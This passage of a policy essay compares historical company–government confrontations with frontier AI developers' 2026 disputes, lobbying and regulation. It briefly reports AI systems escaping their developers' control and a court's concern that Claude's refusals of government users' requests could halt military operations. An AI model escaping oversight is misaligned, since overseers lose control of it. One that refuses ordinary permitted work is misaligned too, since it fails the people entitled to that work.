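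In two cases, the aims went beyond the company's own business, and both cases depended on particular people. Smith wanted his friend to become president, and Musk had his own view of how the war in Ukraine should be fought. This suggests that the risk of a company interfering in politics beyond its own business depends on who controls it as well as on its market power. In a widely held company, shareholders and managers may object to using the service this way, while an owner with nearly complete control can decide alone.

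Known cases of firms using their services to protect their own interests may outnumber partisan cases partly because they are much easier for researchers to find. A company usually fights a regulation openly, because it wants officials and users to know what they could lose, but it would try to hide changes to its rankings meant to help a candidate.

Withholding services worked best when the company asked for something the government could give without abandoning its policy. Australia and Canada could amend their laws and still claim that the platforms were paying for news. Meta wanted to pay nothing in Canada, which left little to negotiate. Timing mattered too. Facebook blocked news in Australia while parliament could still change the bill, whereas Meta's block in Canada began after the law had passed.

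The company must also be able to withstand the interruption. Meta could do without news for years, but Uber could not have left California for long without losing one of its largest markets. Uber's threat was useful because voters had to decide before they could find out whether Uber would leave.

Governments can also learn from earlier confrontations. In December 2024, after Meta had refused to renew its deals with Australian publishers, the Australian government proposed a charge on large platforms that the platforms could reduce by paying publishers. They would owe the charge whether or not they carried news, so blocking news would no longer save them money.

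## Who prevails when a government pushes back?

Facebook and Google fought Australia and Canada over a single law in each country. Governments have also gone much further, by breaking up dominant firms, banning them from contracts or taking their property. AT&T, the American telephone company, fought four political battles over its monopoly in seventy years, with very different results.

### AT&T gives up the telegraph

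The original telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and by 1907 independent companies ran about half of America's telephones. AT&T bought many of them and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines. That refusal was its main leverage, because a telephone that could not reach other cities was less useful. In 1909 AT&T also bought control of Western Union.

In July 1913 the Justice Department sued AT&T over its purchase of a long-distance company in the Pacific Northwest. The postmaster general wanted the government to own the whole network. AT&T settled within five months. Its vice president, Nathan Kingsbury, promised the attorney general that the company would sell Western Union, connect independent companies to its long-distance lines, and stop buying competitors unless regulators approved.

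These promises did little to limit AT&T's hold on telephones. In 1921 Congress allowed regulators to exempt telephone mergers from antitrust law, and the regulators approved nearly every purchase AT&T proposed. By the early 1930s the company had about 80 percent of the country's telephones.

Selling Western Union did not keep AT&T out of telegraphy either. According to *Constructing an Industrial Divide* (Hochfelder 2002), federal regulators tried for decades to keep the telephone and telegraph industries apart, but failed because AT&T controlled key telegraph technologies and had considerable market power. Around 1940, a twenty-word telegram from New York to San Francisco and a reply of the same length cost slightly more than a three-minute telephone call. By the 1960s Western Union offered only token competition.

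### The Pentagon defends AT&T

The Justice Department sued again in January 1949. AT&T's local companies bought nearly all their equipment from its own manufacturer, Western Electric, and the department argued that this shut out competitors and raised telephone bills. It wanted AT&T to sell Western Electric, which would then split into three competing companies.

But the military relied on Western Electric and on Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, for radar and antiaircraft missiles. A few months after the lawsuit to split up AT&T began, President Truman asked the company to manage Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

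Defense officials asked the Justice Department to postpone the case during the Korean War. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson wrote to the attorney general that separating Western Electric from AT&T would harm national security. House investigators later found that AT&T had helped draft the letter.

The government gave up its main demand after seven years, when both sides accepted a 1956 court decree that let AT&T keep Western Electric. In return, AT&T had to license nearly 8,000 existing patents, mostly for free, and stay out of almost every business except regulated telecommunications and government work. The business restriction was a real concession, because it kept AT&T from selling computers.

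The case is good evidence that a government's dependence on a company can protect that company. It is weaker evidence about market power, because the Pentagon needed AT&T's engineers more than its telephone monopoly. A company with the same laboratories and several competitors might have received the same protection. The Eisenhower administration, which took office in 1953, may also have been more willing to settle than Truman's.

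### A bill with almost 200 sponsors

In the late 1960s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began to let other companies sell telephone equipment and long-distance service. AT&T asked Congress to stop this. The Consumer Communications Reform Act of 1976, often called the "Bell Bill", would have made it very hard for the FCC to license competing long-distance companies and let AT&T buy its competitors.

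Few companies have had more potential influence in Congress than AT&T, which had almost a million employees and about three million shareholders, spread across every district. AT&T argued that long-distance profits kept local telephone bills low, so competition would cost households money. Almost 200 members of Congress sponsored the bill it backed.

The bill never reached a vote in either chamber. MCI, a new long-distance company, opposed it, as did computer companies, equipment makers, large business customers, the FCC and the Justice Department. Sponsoring the bill had pleased AT&T's many employees at little political risk, and most sponsors did not fight for it once hearings revealed the opposition.

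AT&T's failure to get the bill passed fits the pluralist view that other organized groups can stop a dominant firm. It also shows the limits of relying on users for political support. People needed their telephones, but nobody expected to lose service if the bill failed, and the warning about higher phone charges was abstract. AT&T also wanted Congress to change policy, and lobbying usually works better for defending the status quo.

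### The break-up

While AT&T lobbied for the bill, it was facing a third antitrust suit. The Justice Department had sued in November 1974, accusing AT&T of using its control of local telephone lines to shut out competitors in long-distance service and equipment. The trial began in 1981, shortly before Ronald Reagan became president.

The Pentagon again defended AT&T. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defense secretary, urged the Justice Department to drop the case because the military relied on the company's unified network. The commerce secretary also wanted to end it, but William Baxter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, insisted on continuing. When the administration sought a delay so that Congress could pass a law instead, Judge Harold Greene refused. In September 1981 he also refused to dismiss the case, and wrote that the government's evidence showed AT&T had broken the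 law in several ways over many years.

AT&T settled in January 1982 and agreed to give up its local telephone companies, which held about three quarters of its assets. The local companies became seven independent regional companies in 1984. AT&T kept its long-distance business, Western Electric and Bell Labs, and could finally enter the computer business.

The military depended on AT&T in 1981 much as it had in 1953, so dependence cannot explain why the outcomes differed. One difference was that a judge who did not answer to the defense secretary was already hearing the case. Another was that the settlement addressed the Pentagon's concern by requiring the regional companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security.

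AT&T's share of the long-distance market fell from about 90 percent in 1984 to less than half by the end of the 1990s. The local companies later merged with one another, and one of them bought AT&T in 2005 and took its name. The new AT&T was very large, but it had to compete with cable and mobile companies that the old one never faced.

### Standard Oil and Google

The break-up of Standard Oil was simpler because the government could do it without interrupting the oil supply. The company had once refined about 90 percent of American oil. Its executives gave about $100,000 to Theodore Roosevelt's 1904 campaign, but his administration sued the company two years later. In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld an order splitting it into 34 companies, which kept operating the same refineries and pipelines. Shareholders received stock in each company, and John D. Rockefeller became richer as the stocks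 rose. The break-up reduced Standard Oil's market power over time but left its owners with more money to spend on politics.

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. Google handled about 90 percent of American searches and paid companies like Apple and Mozilla to make it the default search engine on their devices and browsers. Apple alone received about $20 billion in 2022. In August 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

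In September 2025 the judge banned exclusive contracts and ordered Google to share some search data with competitors. But he rejected the government's request to make Google sell its Chrome browser and let Google keep paying for default placement. He thought that a ban on payments could severely hurt the companies receiving them, and that AI chatbots had begun to give Google real competition. In December 2025 he limited default contracts to one year. Google and the government both appealed in early 2026.

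The government won its case against Google but got a milder remedy than it wanted, partly because other companies depended on Google's money. The judge also had a legal reason to prefer a narrow remedy to a break-up.

### ITT in Chile and Ant in China

In 1970 International Telephone and Telegraph (ITT), an American conglomerate, owned 70 percent of Chile's telephone company. ITT feared that the socialist presidential candidate Salvador Allende would nationalize the telephone company. It gave at least $350,000 to a conservative opponent, after the CIA advised it on how to deliver the money. When Allende won the most votes, ITT offered the U.S. government up to $1 million to help keep him out of office. The government did not accept the money, and Allende became president.

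Chile took control of the telephone company in 1971. Compensation talks collapsed in 1972 after an American columnist published ITT's internal memos about stopping Allende. In 1973 a military coup overthrew him, and the new regime agreed to pay ITT about $125 million.

ITT ended up on the winning side, but there is little reason to think it caused the outcome. The CIA had worked against Allende since the 1964 election, and President Nixon opposed him for Cold War reasons. ITT's monopoly gave it little protection in Chile, because the government could take over the telephone exchanges and keep them running.

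The Chinese payments company Ant Group had even more users, with about a billion people on its Alipay app. In late 2020 it was preparing a share sale worth more than $34 billion. On October 24 Jack Ma, the founder of Ant and of the online retailer Alibaba, publicly criticized China's financial regulators. Ten days later, the authorities stopped the sale. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) for forcing merchants to sell only on its platform, and in 2023 Ma gave up control of Ant.

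The authorities had reasons besides Ma's speech. Ant arranged huge numbers of consumer loans but left almost all of the risk with banks, and regulators were already working on stricter rules for such lending. But how quickly they acted suggests that the speech mattered. Ant's popularity did not protect it, partly because Alipay kept working, so its users lost nothing they would have noticed. After China's economy slowed, the government became friendlier to technology companies, and President Xi Jinping invited Ma to a meeting with business leaders in February 2025.

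### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon protected AT&T, but in 2026 it led the action against Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military work had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon still gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

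In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that the law had not kept up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected that a supplier should not have a veto over military operations.

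At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both essential and a danger to national security.

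Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even unrelated business. The Pentagon formalized the designation on March 3.

Anthropic had limited leverage. It could refuse to sign a contract, but it could not see how the military used Claude or switch Claude off, and it offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Its competitor OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The government could do much more damage because many of Anthropic's other customers were also government contractors. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company said the full measures could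 cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

However, the government still wanted Anthropic's technology. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about a new contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity work. News outlets soon reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were using it.

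### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the designation under one of the laws, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On August 27 she ruled all three unlawful.

The Pentagon had argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Lin found undisputed evidence that Anthropic cannot access or change a model once the military has it. The government then argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it. Lin concluded that the government's only remaining justification was a lack of "trust", and that officials based this distrust mainly on Anthropic's public criticism. She considered the measures illegal retaliation for speech, though she agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another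 supplier.

The other case went straight to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing military technology during an armed conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

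On September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), D.C. Circuit Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under a 2018 law. According to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026), they pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once kept it from doing what government users asked. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because it supported AI regulation. Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of an overly constrained model shutting down during a military operation, in an opinion quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, dissented.

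The two rulings may be partly compatible, because the law in the California case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the 2018 law covers manipulation by any person. But the judges also interpreted similar events differently. Lin noted that when Claude refused requests from a public health agency, the agency was using the ordinary commercial version instead of the one for national security customers. She saw no evidence of malice. The Washington majority considered a model that might refuse an order to be a risk regardless of anyone's motives.

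The courts also disagree about what would have happened if Anthropic had refused quietly. The government says it would have seen the same risk. Its best evidence is that Anthropic had publicly advocated AI safety for years, and officials acted only when the company refused the contract. Lin's best evidence is that the same restrictions had been in place for two years without any sign of distrust, and that Hegseth's announcement attacked the company's "arrogance" and ideology. Because the refusal and the public dispute happened together, the timing alone can't show which one led officials to act.

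Thayer (2026), who had filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the Washington majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

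On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The August ruling may not be final either. Weinger (2026), in *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, wrote that the government was likely to appeal it.

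Neither side has clearly won. Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and the rest of its government business, but the Pentagon can still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on those systems. The government is also divided. In September, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

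### Nineteen days off the market

In a separate confrontation, Anthropic complied immediately when the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12, 2026, to force it to withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October, describes the resulting arrangement as a licensing system in practice, even though a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

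Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon, which is one customer, but the export controls threatened sales of its best products to everyone. The government also did not need to win a lawsuit before imposing them, and a court might have taken longer than 19 days just to schedule a hearing on the merits.

### What decides the outcome

| Confrontation | The firm's main leverage | What the state did | Who yielded | Time |
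|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Oil, 1906–1911 | Refined most American oil | Sued to split it up | The company | 4.5 years |
| AT&T, 1913 | Long-distance lines that rivals needed | Sued over an acquisition | AT&T, at little cost | 5 months |
| AT&T, 1949–1956 | Military research and manufacturing | Sued to separate its manufacturer | Mainly the government | 7 years |
| AT&T, 1974–1982 | National network, a million employees | Sued to break it up | AT&T | 7 years |
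| ITT in Chile, 1970–1974 | Access to Washington | Took over its telephone company | ITT, until a coup | Less than a year to the takeover |
| Ant and Alibaba, from 2020 | A billion users | Stopped a share sale, imposed fines | The companies | 10 days to stop the sale |
| Google search, from 2020 | Users' habits, payments to partners | Sued over its monopoly | Google, in part | 5 years to the first remedies |
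| Anthropic and the Pentagon, 2026 | A model already in military use | Banned it from government work | Neither so far | 9 months and continuing |
| Anthropic's export controls, 2026 | Demand for its best models | Forced two models off the market | Anthropic | 19 days |

Governments got much of what they wanted in most of these cases, and they were slow mainly where they had to persuade a judge. China stopped Ant's share sale in ten days, and the Commerce Department got Anthropic's models withdrawn at least as quickly. The delay in American antitrust cases therefore reflects legal procedure more than the companies' political strength.

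Delay still benefits a company, even if it eventually loses. If a monopoly earns an extra $1 billion a year, seven years in court bring it $7 billion, minus lawyers' fees. But the same court procedures protect companies from officials who want to capture them for political ends. Within a month, Judge Lin blocked the order cutting Anthropic off from military contractors, whereas Ma had no comparable court.

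Dependence on a company makes a state more cautious, though the evidence is mixed. Dependence helped AT&T in 1956 but did not save it in 1982. It matters most when the state can't keep the service running without the company's cooperation. Governments could break up Standard Oil, seize ITT's exchanges or restructure Ant while customers kept using the same services, but the Pentagon could not force Bell Labs' scientists to be inventive. An ally inside the government also helps a company, because government departments often want different things.

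These cases are a biased sample, because a government that expects to lose may never start a fight. Suppose officials consider acting against 100 companies and drop the idea in 60 cases because they need the company too much. If they win 32 of the other 40, their recorded success rate is 80 percent, but they have prevailed over only 32 of the 100. Western Union's history shows how much a list of confrontations can miss. Between 1866 and 1890, according to Hochfelder, reformers introduced more than seventy bills in Congress to create a government telegraph service, but none succeeded. Wolff, in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*, describes the one early law that passed as a limited compromise.

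The opposite bias is also possible, because companies that give in early leave no confrontation to study. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns. Some may not have shared them, while others may have decided not to risk an argument with the Pentagon.

Evidence of an abandoned case occasionally becomes public. In 2012, lawyers at the Federal Trade Commission recommended suing Google over several of its practices, while the agency's economists advised against it. The commissioners closed the investigation in January 2013 without suing. The public learned of the lawyers' recommendation only in 2015, after the agency accidentally gave part of their memo to *The Wall Street Journal*. The memo does not show that the commissioners feared Google, and they may have agreed with the economists. But without that accident, few people outside the agency would have known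 how close the government had come to suing Google years before it did.

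## What the record predicts for frontier AI developers

The history of earlier technology companies supports five predictions about frontier AI developers:

- Their political operations will grow with the companies and persist.
- They will win most often on technical provisions that few voters notice, and least often on questions that many voters care about.
- They will seek government contracts and present their own success as a national interest.
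- They will rarely withhold their services openly, and will do so mainly to stop a regulation that other governments might copy.
- Governments will assert control over them once security is at stake.

Most of the evidence behind these predictions predates 2023, so they can be tested against later events. But the test is weak, because anyone writing them in December 2026 already knows how most fights over AI law have gone.

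### Political operations that grow and persist

McCarty and Shahshahani found that companies spend more on lobbying as their revenue grows, and Cowgill and colleagues found that companies with an in-house lobbying team rarely stop lobbying. OpenAI and Anthropic will therefore probably become permanent participants in politics.

OpenAI and Anthropic both lobbied little in 2023. By 2026 they were working on bills in Congress and several states, and Anthropic had drafted a federal bill. In the post *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane backed four California bills, including one on standards for AI auditors and one on protections for young people.

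OpenAI's position on state AI laws can seem to conflict with its president's political spending. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane praises "reverse federalism", in which states adopt similar safety laws that lead to a national standard. OpenAI's president helps fund Leading the Future, which wants Congress to override state laws. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that these positions are consistent if the company cares about who writes the rules. Alternatively, the president may be spending his own money to promote his own views.

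Company size may not be the main reason for this growth, because lawmakers also became much more interested in AI during these years. If political operations shrink when that interest fades, then the interest was driving them, but it has not faded yet. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect AI money in the 2028 election to far exceed what the industry spent on the midterms.

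### Technical provisions and public fights

Culpepper's theory of quiet politics implies that developers should have the most influence over details that voters never hear about. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, was the first big test. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm.

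OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate instead. Wiener replied that he doubted Congress would act, and that the bill only required large developers to do the safety testing they had already promised, according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owns a competing developer, xAI, supported the bill, as ITPro's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered the most expensive models regardless of how risky their uses were.

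The veto counts somewhat against the prediction, because the bill's opponents won despite national press coverage. But they had already lost in the legislature and needed to persuade only the governor.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it omits SB 1047's liability and shutdown rules. Legislators also dropped an audit requirement before passing it. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI did not, and it asked in a letter to Newsom (OpenAI, 2025) that California not duplicate what the company was already doing under a European code of practice and a federal testing agreement. The law grants only a small part of this request, by allowing the state to accept incident reports made under an equivalent federal rule.

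New York's RAISE Act also became milder on its way into law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that such fines could hurt smaller companies. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill if legislators brought it closer to California's law. The final version dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, but it requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Few voters could have followed these changes, which fits the prediction.

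Developers do not always try to weaken technical rules. In Illinois, SB 315 requires annual independent audits of developers' safety practices (Edinger 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). California had dropped this kind of rule, yet OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 before it passed (Zimmermann 2026, *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models*). But OpenAI had also supported another Illinois bill that would limit developers' liability for catastrophic harm (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm*).

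Developers' biggest defeat was over preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In May 2025 the House put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a very long budget bill, in a few paragraphs that hardly anyone had read. OpenAI, Google and Meta had asked the Trump administration for relief from differing state rules, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly called the ban too blunt. Once governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups drew attention to the ban and campaigned against it, the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1.

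In December 2025 President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Six months later, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (Levy, 2026) found that some states were regulating AI even more. Proposals in Congress have become more modest. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). By December, none of the three main bills on frontier AI overrode stronger state laws.

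Anthropic's draft federal bill is close to a natural experiment on the effect of publicity. Anthropic had shown the draft to a small number of congressional offices, according to a statement by its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino (reprinted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). *Politico* published the text on October 16, 2026. Within days, after criticism from AI safety advocates, Anthropic said it would rewrite the preemption wording, which it called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Most of the critics were specialists rather than ordinary voters, so even a little publicity can make quiet lobbying harder.

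Developers also compromise on questions voters care about. In January 2026 OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media merged their rival California ballot proposals on children's use of chatbots, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Child Safety Group Back Compromise California Measure* (2026).

### The European AI Act

In Europe, developers influenced the details of the EU's AI Act but could not stop it. OpenAI argued in 2022 that general-purpose systems like its GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents that *Time* published in 2023. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for such models with self-regulation. Two young developers, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, wanted lighter rules.

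The final law kept binding duties for the most powerful models but left much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with input from the companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the law.

This mostly fits the prediction about technical provisions. But European governments had their own reasons to protect local developers, so it is unclear how much the lobbying mattered. OpenAI's letter to Newsom also shows how a developer can use a rule in one place to argue against a rule in another.

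### Contracts and the national interest

AT&T's work for the military helped it keep its manufacturing business in 1956, so AI developers have a reason to become useful to the government too. In mid-2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI received Pentagon agreements the same size as Anthropic's. That August, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 for a year. The low price makes sense if the companies expect agencies to keep paying once they rely on the chatbots, although it is also cheap advertising.

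Developers often describe their success as a national interest. While SB 53 was pending, OpenAI (2025) asked Californians to imagine trying to win the Space Race under rules that differed from state to state. According to PYMNTS, the company also argued that Chinese developers would ignore state laws and benefit from the burden on their American competitors.

Competition with China can also be an argument for regulation, and Amodei has long used it to call for stricter export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms in 2026 shows that a developer may want government contracts but still reject some terms.

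There is much less evidence that the argument works. Supporters of preemption relied heavily on competition with China and still lost 99 to 1 in the Senate. A company that describes its product as vital to national security also gives officials a reason to control it.

### Threats to leave

AI developers have so far made few threats like those Facebook and Google made over Australia's news law, which other countries could copy. In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman said the company might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said it had no plans to leave.

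Meta went further in July 2024, when it said it would not release its new multimodal models in the EU because the regulatory environment was too unpredictable. It was in a dispute with European regulators over using people's posts to train AI. Meta openly withheld the models, but Europeans had plenty of others to choose from, and the EU kept its privacy rules.

Leaving a state is an even weaker threat. When opponents of SB 1047 warned that it could drive companies out of California, Wiener replied that moving would make no sense, because the bill applied to any company doing business there.

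Competition may be the main reason such threats are rare. If OpenAI left a country over a new law, its users could switch to Gemini or Claude within minutes. The prediction is therefore largely untested in the situation that matters most, when a developer has no close substitute. The leading developers could also withdraw together, but that would require an agreement that might break antitrust law.

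### Control once security is at stake

Government control imposed for security reasons does not always hurt a company. The U.S. government took over the telephone and telegraph networks in July 1918, during the First World War, and returned them a year later. AT&T's managers kept running its network, and the postmaster general approved higher telephone rates.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the export controls of June 2026 both fit the prediction, but the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026 fits less well. AI systems had escaped their developers' control that summer, and on September 16 a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding standards set by the government rather than the companies. The letter, published by coalition member Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), also called for mandatory independent audits.

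In a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding", OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (which owns xAI) promised four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the accord made self-regulation Washington's official response to the summer's failures. The signers disagreed on whether that was enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that trust and innovation were not in conflict.

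The accord originally had no deadlines. In December the companies agreed to form safety teams, hire external auditors and announce a timeline for technical controls by December 31. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027, and to "aim" for an independent board committee to meet by then. But the promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

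Congress has moved slowly. By mid-September 2026, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Around the same time, OpenAI backed the audit requirement in one of the proposals, the FRONTIER Act. The company had not previously supported a federal audit mandate, according to CBS News (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

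Anthropic's draft differs sharply from the three main bills that were before Congress in early December:

| Proposal | Who would check the models | How the government could block a model | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's leaked draft | Outside evaluators, who could certify themselves | The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court | Overridden for frontier AI |
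| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organizations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous models | Kept |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Developers would need approval before release | Kept |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary could block release | Kept |

Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The court would also have to weigh the harm to the developer from blocking it. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. Hashim (2026) concluded in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's business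 interests had won out over its safety concerns, though he praised the draft's security provisions.

Another possible explanation for the court requirement is that the government had punished Anthropic twice that year, once in a way that a federal judge considered retaliation for speech. A company with that experience might want a judge to review any order to withdraw a model, even if it sincerely supports regulation. The rule would protect developers from political pressure, but it would also delay a justified order in an emergency.

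The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control. Hashim and colleagues point out that it would let officials limit how fast a developer's models improve. But most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, and it had just one Republican supporter. So far, the government has asserted control mainly through executive orders, contracts and export rules, which require no new law and which a later president could reverse.

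### Do developers support safety rules to keep rivals out?

Some critics think developers want regulation because it keeps competitors out of the market. The investor Marc Andreessen made this argument in 2023, comparing AI executives who call for regulation to the bootleggers who profited from Prohibition. He has a stake in the question, since his firm invests in AI start-ups.

A frontier model is very expensive to train but cheap to run for each additional user, which favors a few large developers. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) warns that those developers could use lobbying to keep others out. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites Olson's theory to argue that rules written for a particular technology tend to entrench established companies.

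The conduct of some developers fits this argument. Altman proposed a licensing agency for powerful models when he testified to the Senate in 2023. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, saying it wanted to raise safety standards across the industry. Fortune (2026) quotes an expert who thought safety was only part of the motive.

How much a rule hurts competitors depends on its design. Suppose complying with a safety law costs $5 million a year. That is 0.025 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion in sales, but 10 percent for a start-up with $50 million. SB 53's main duties, however, apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The $5 million would be less than 1 percent of revenue for those developers, and the start-up would avoid most of the cost. The original FRONTIER Act also set lighter requirements for smaller developers,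 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The companies' disagreements are also hard to reconcile with a common plan to keep rivals out. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, though they had the money to comply with it. Anthropic supported rules that it must itself follow, and its leaked draft would have made it harder to block any developer's model, including a new competitor's.

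But a company can support a rule that binds it and still gain an advantage. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws center on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting. A developer that already publishes a safety plan pays little extra under such a law, while a large competitor without one has to catch up. This explains the developers' behavior better than a plan to exclude start-ups does, because it accounts for the exemptions. It is also compatible with a sincere interest in safety, since a company that takes expensive precautions has reason to want its competitors to take them too.

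Licensing could exclude more companies than transparency rules do. If every new model needs approval, an established developer with a large legal team can probably get it faster than a newcomer. Researchers could test this by checking whether new developers become rarer, or release models more slowly, in places that adopt licensing. The existing state laws are too recent to test this way, since SB 53 took effect only in January 2026.

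### What has happened and what remains untested

The confidence levels in the table below are judgments rather than calculations. High confidence means a roughly nine in ten chance over the next five years, medium about two in three, and low about even.

| Prediction | Borne out by December 2026 | Not yet tested | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political operations grow and persist | They have grown since 2023 | Whether they survive falling revenue or a loss of interest in Congress | High for growth, medium for persistence |
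| Developers win on technical provisions and lose on salient ones | New York softened its bill; the Senate rejected preemption | Whether they can weaken audit rules once regulators write the details | Medium |
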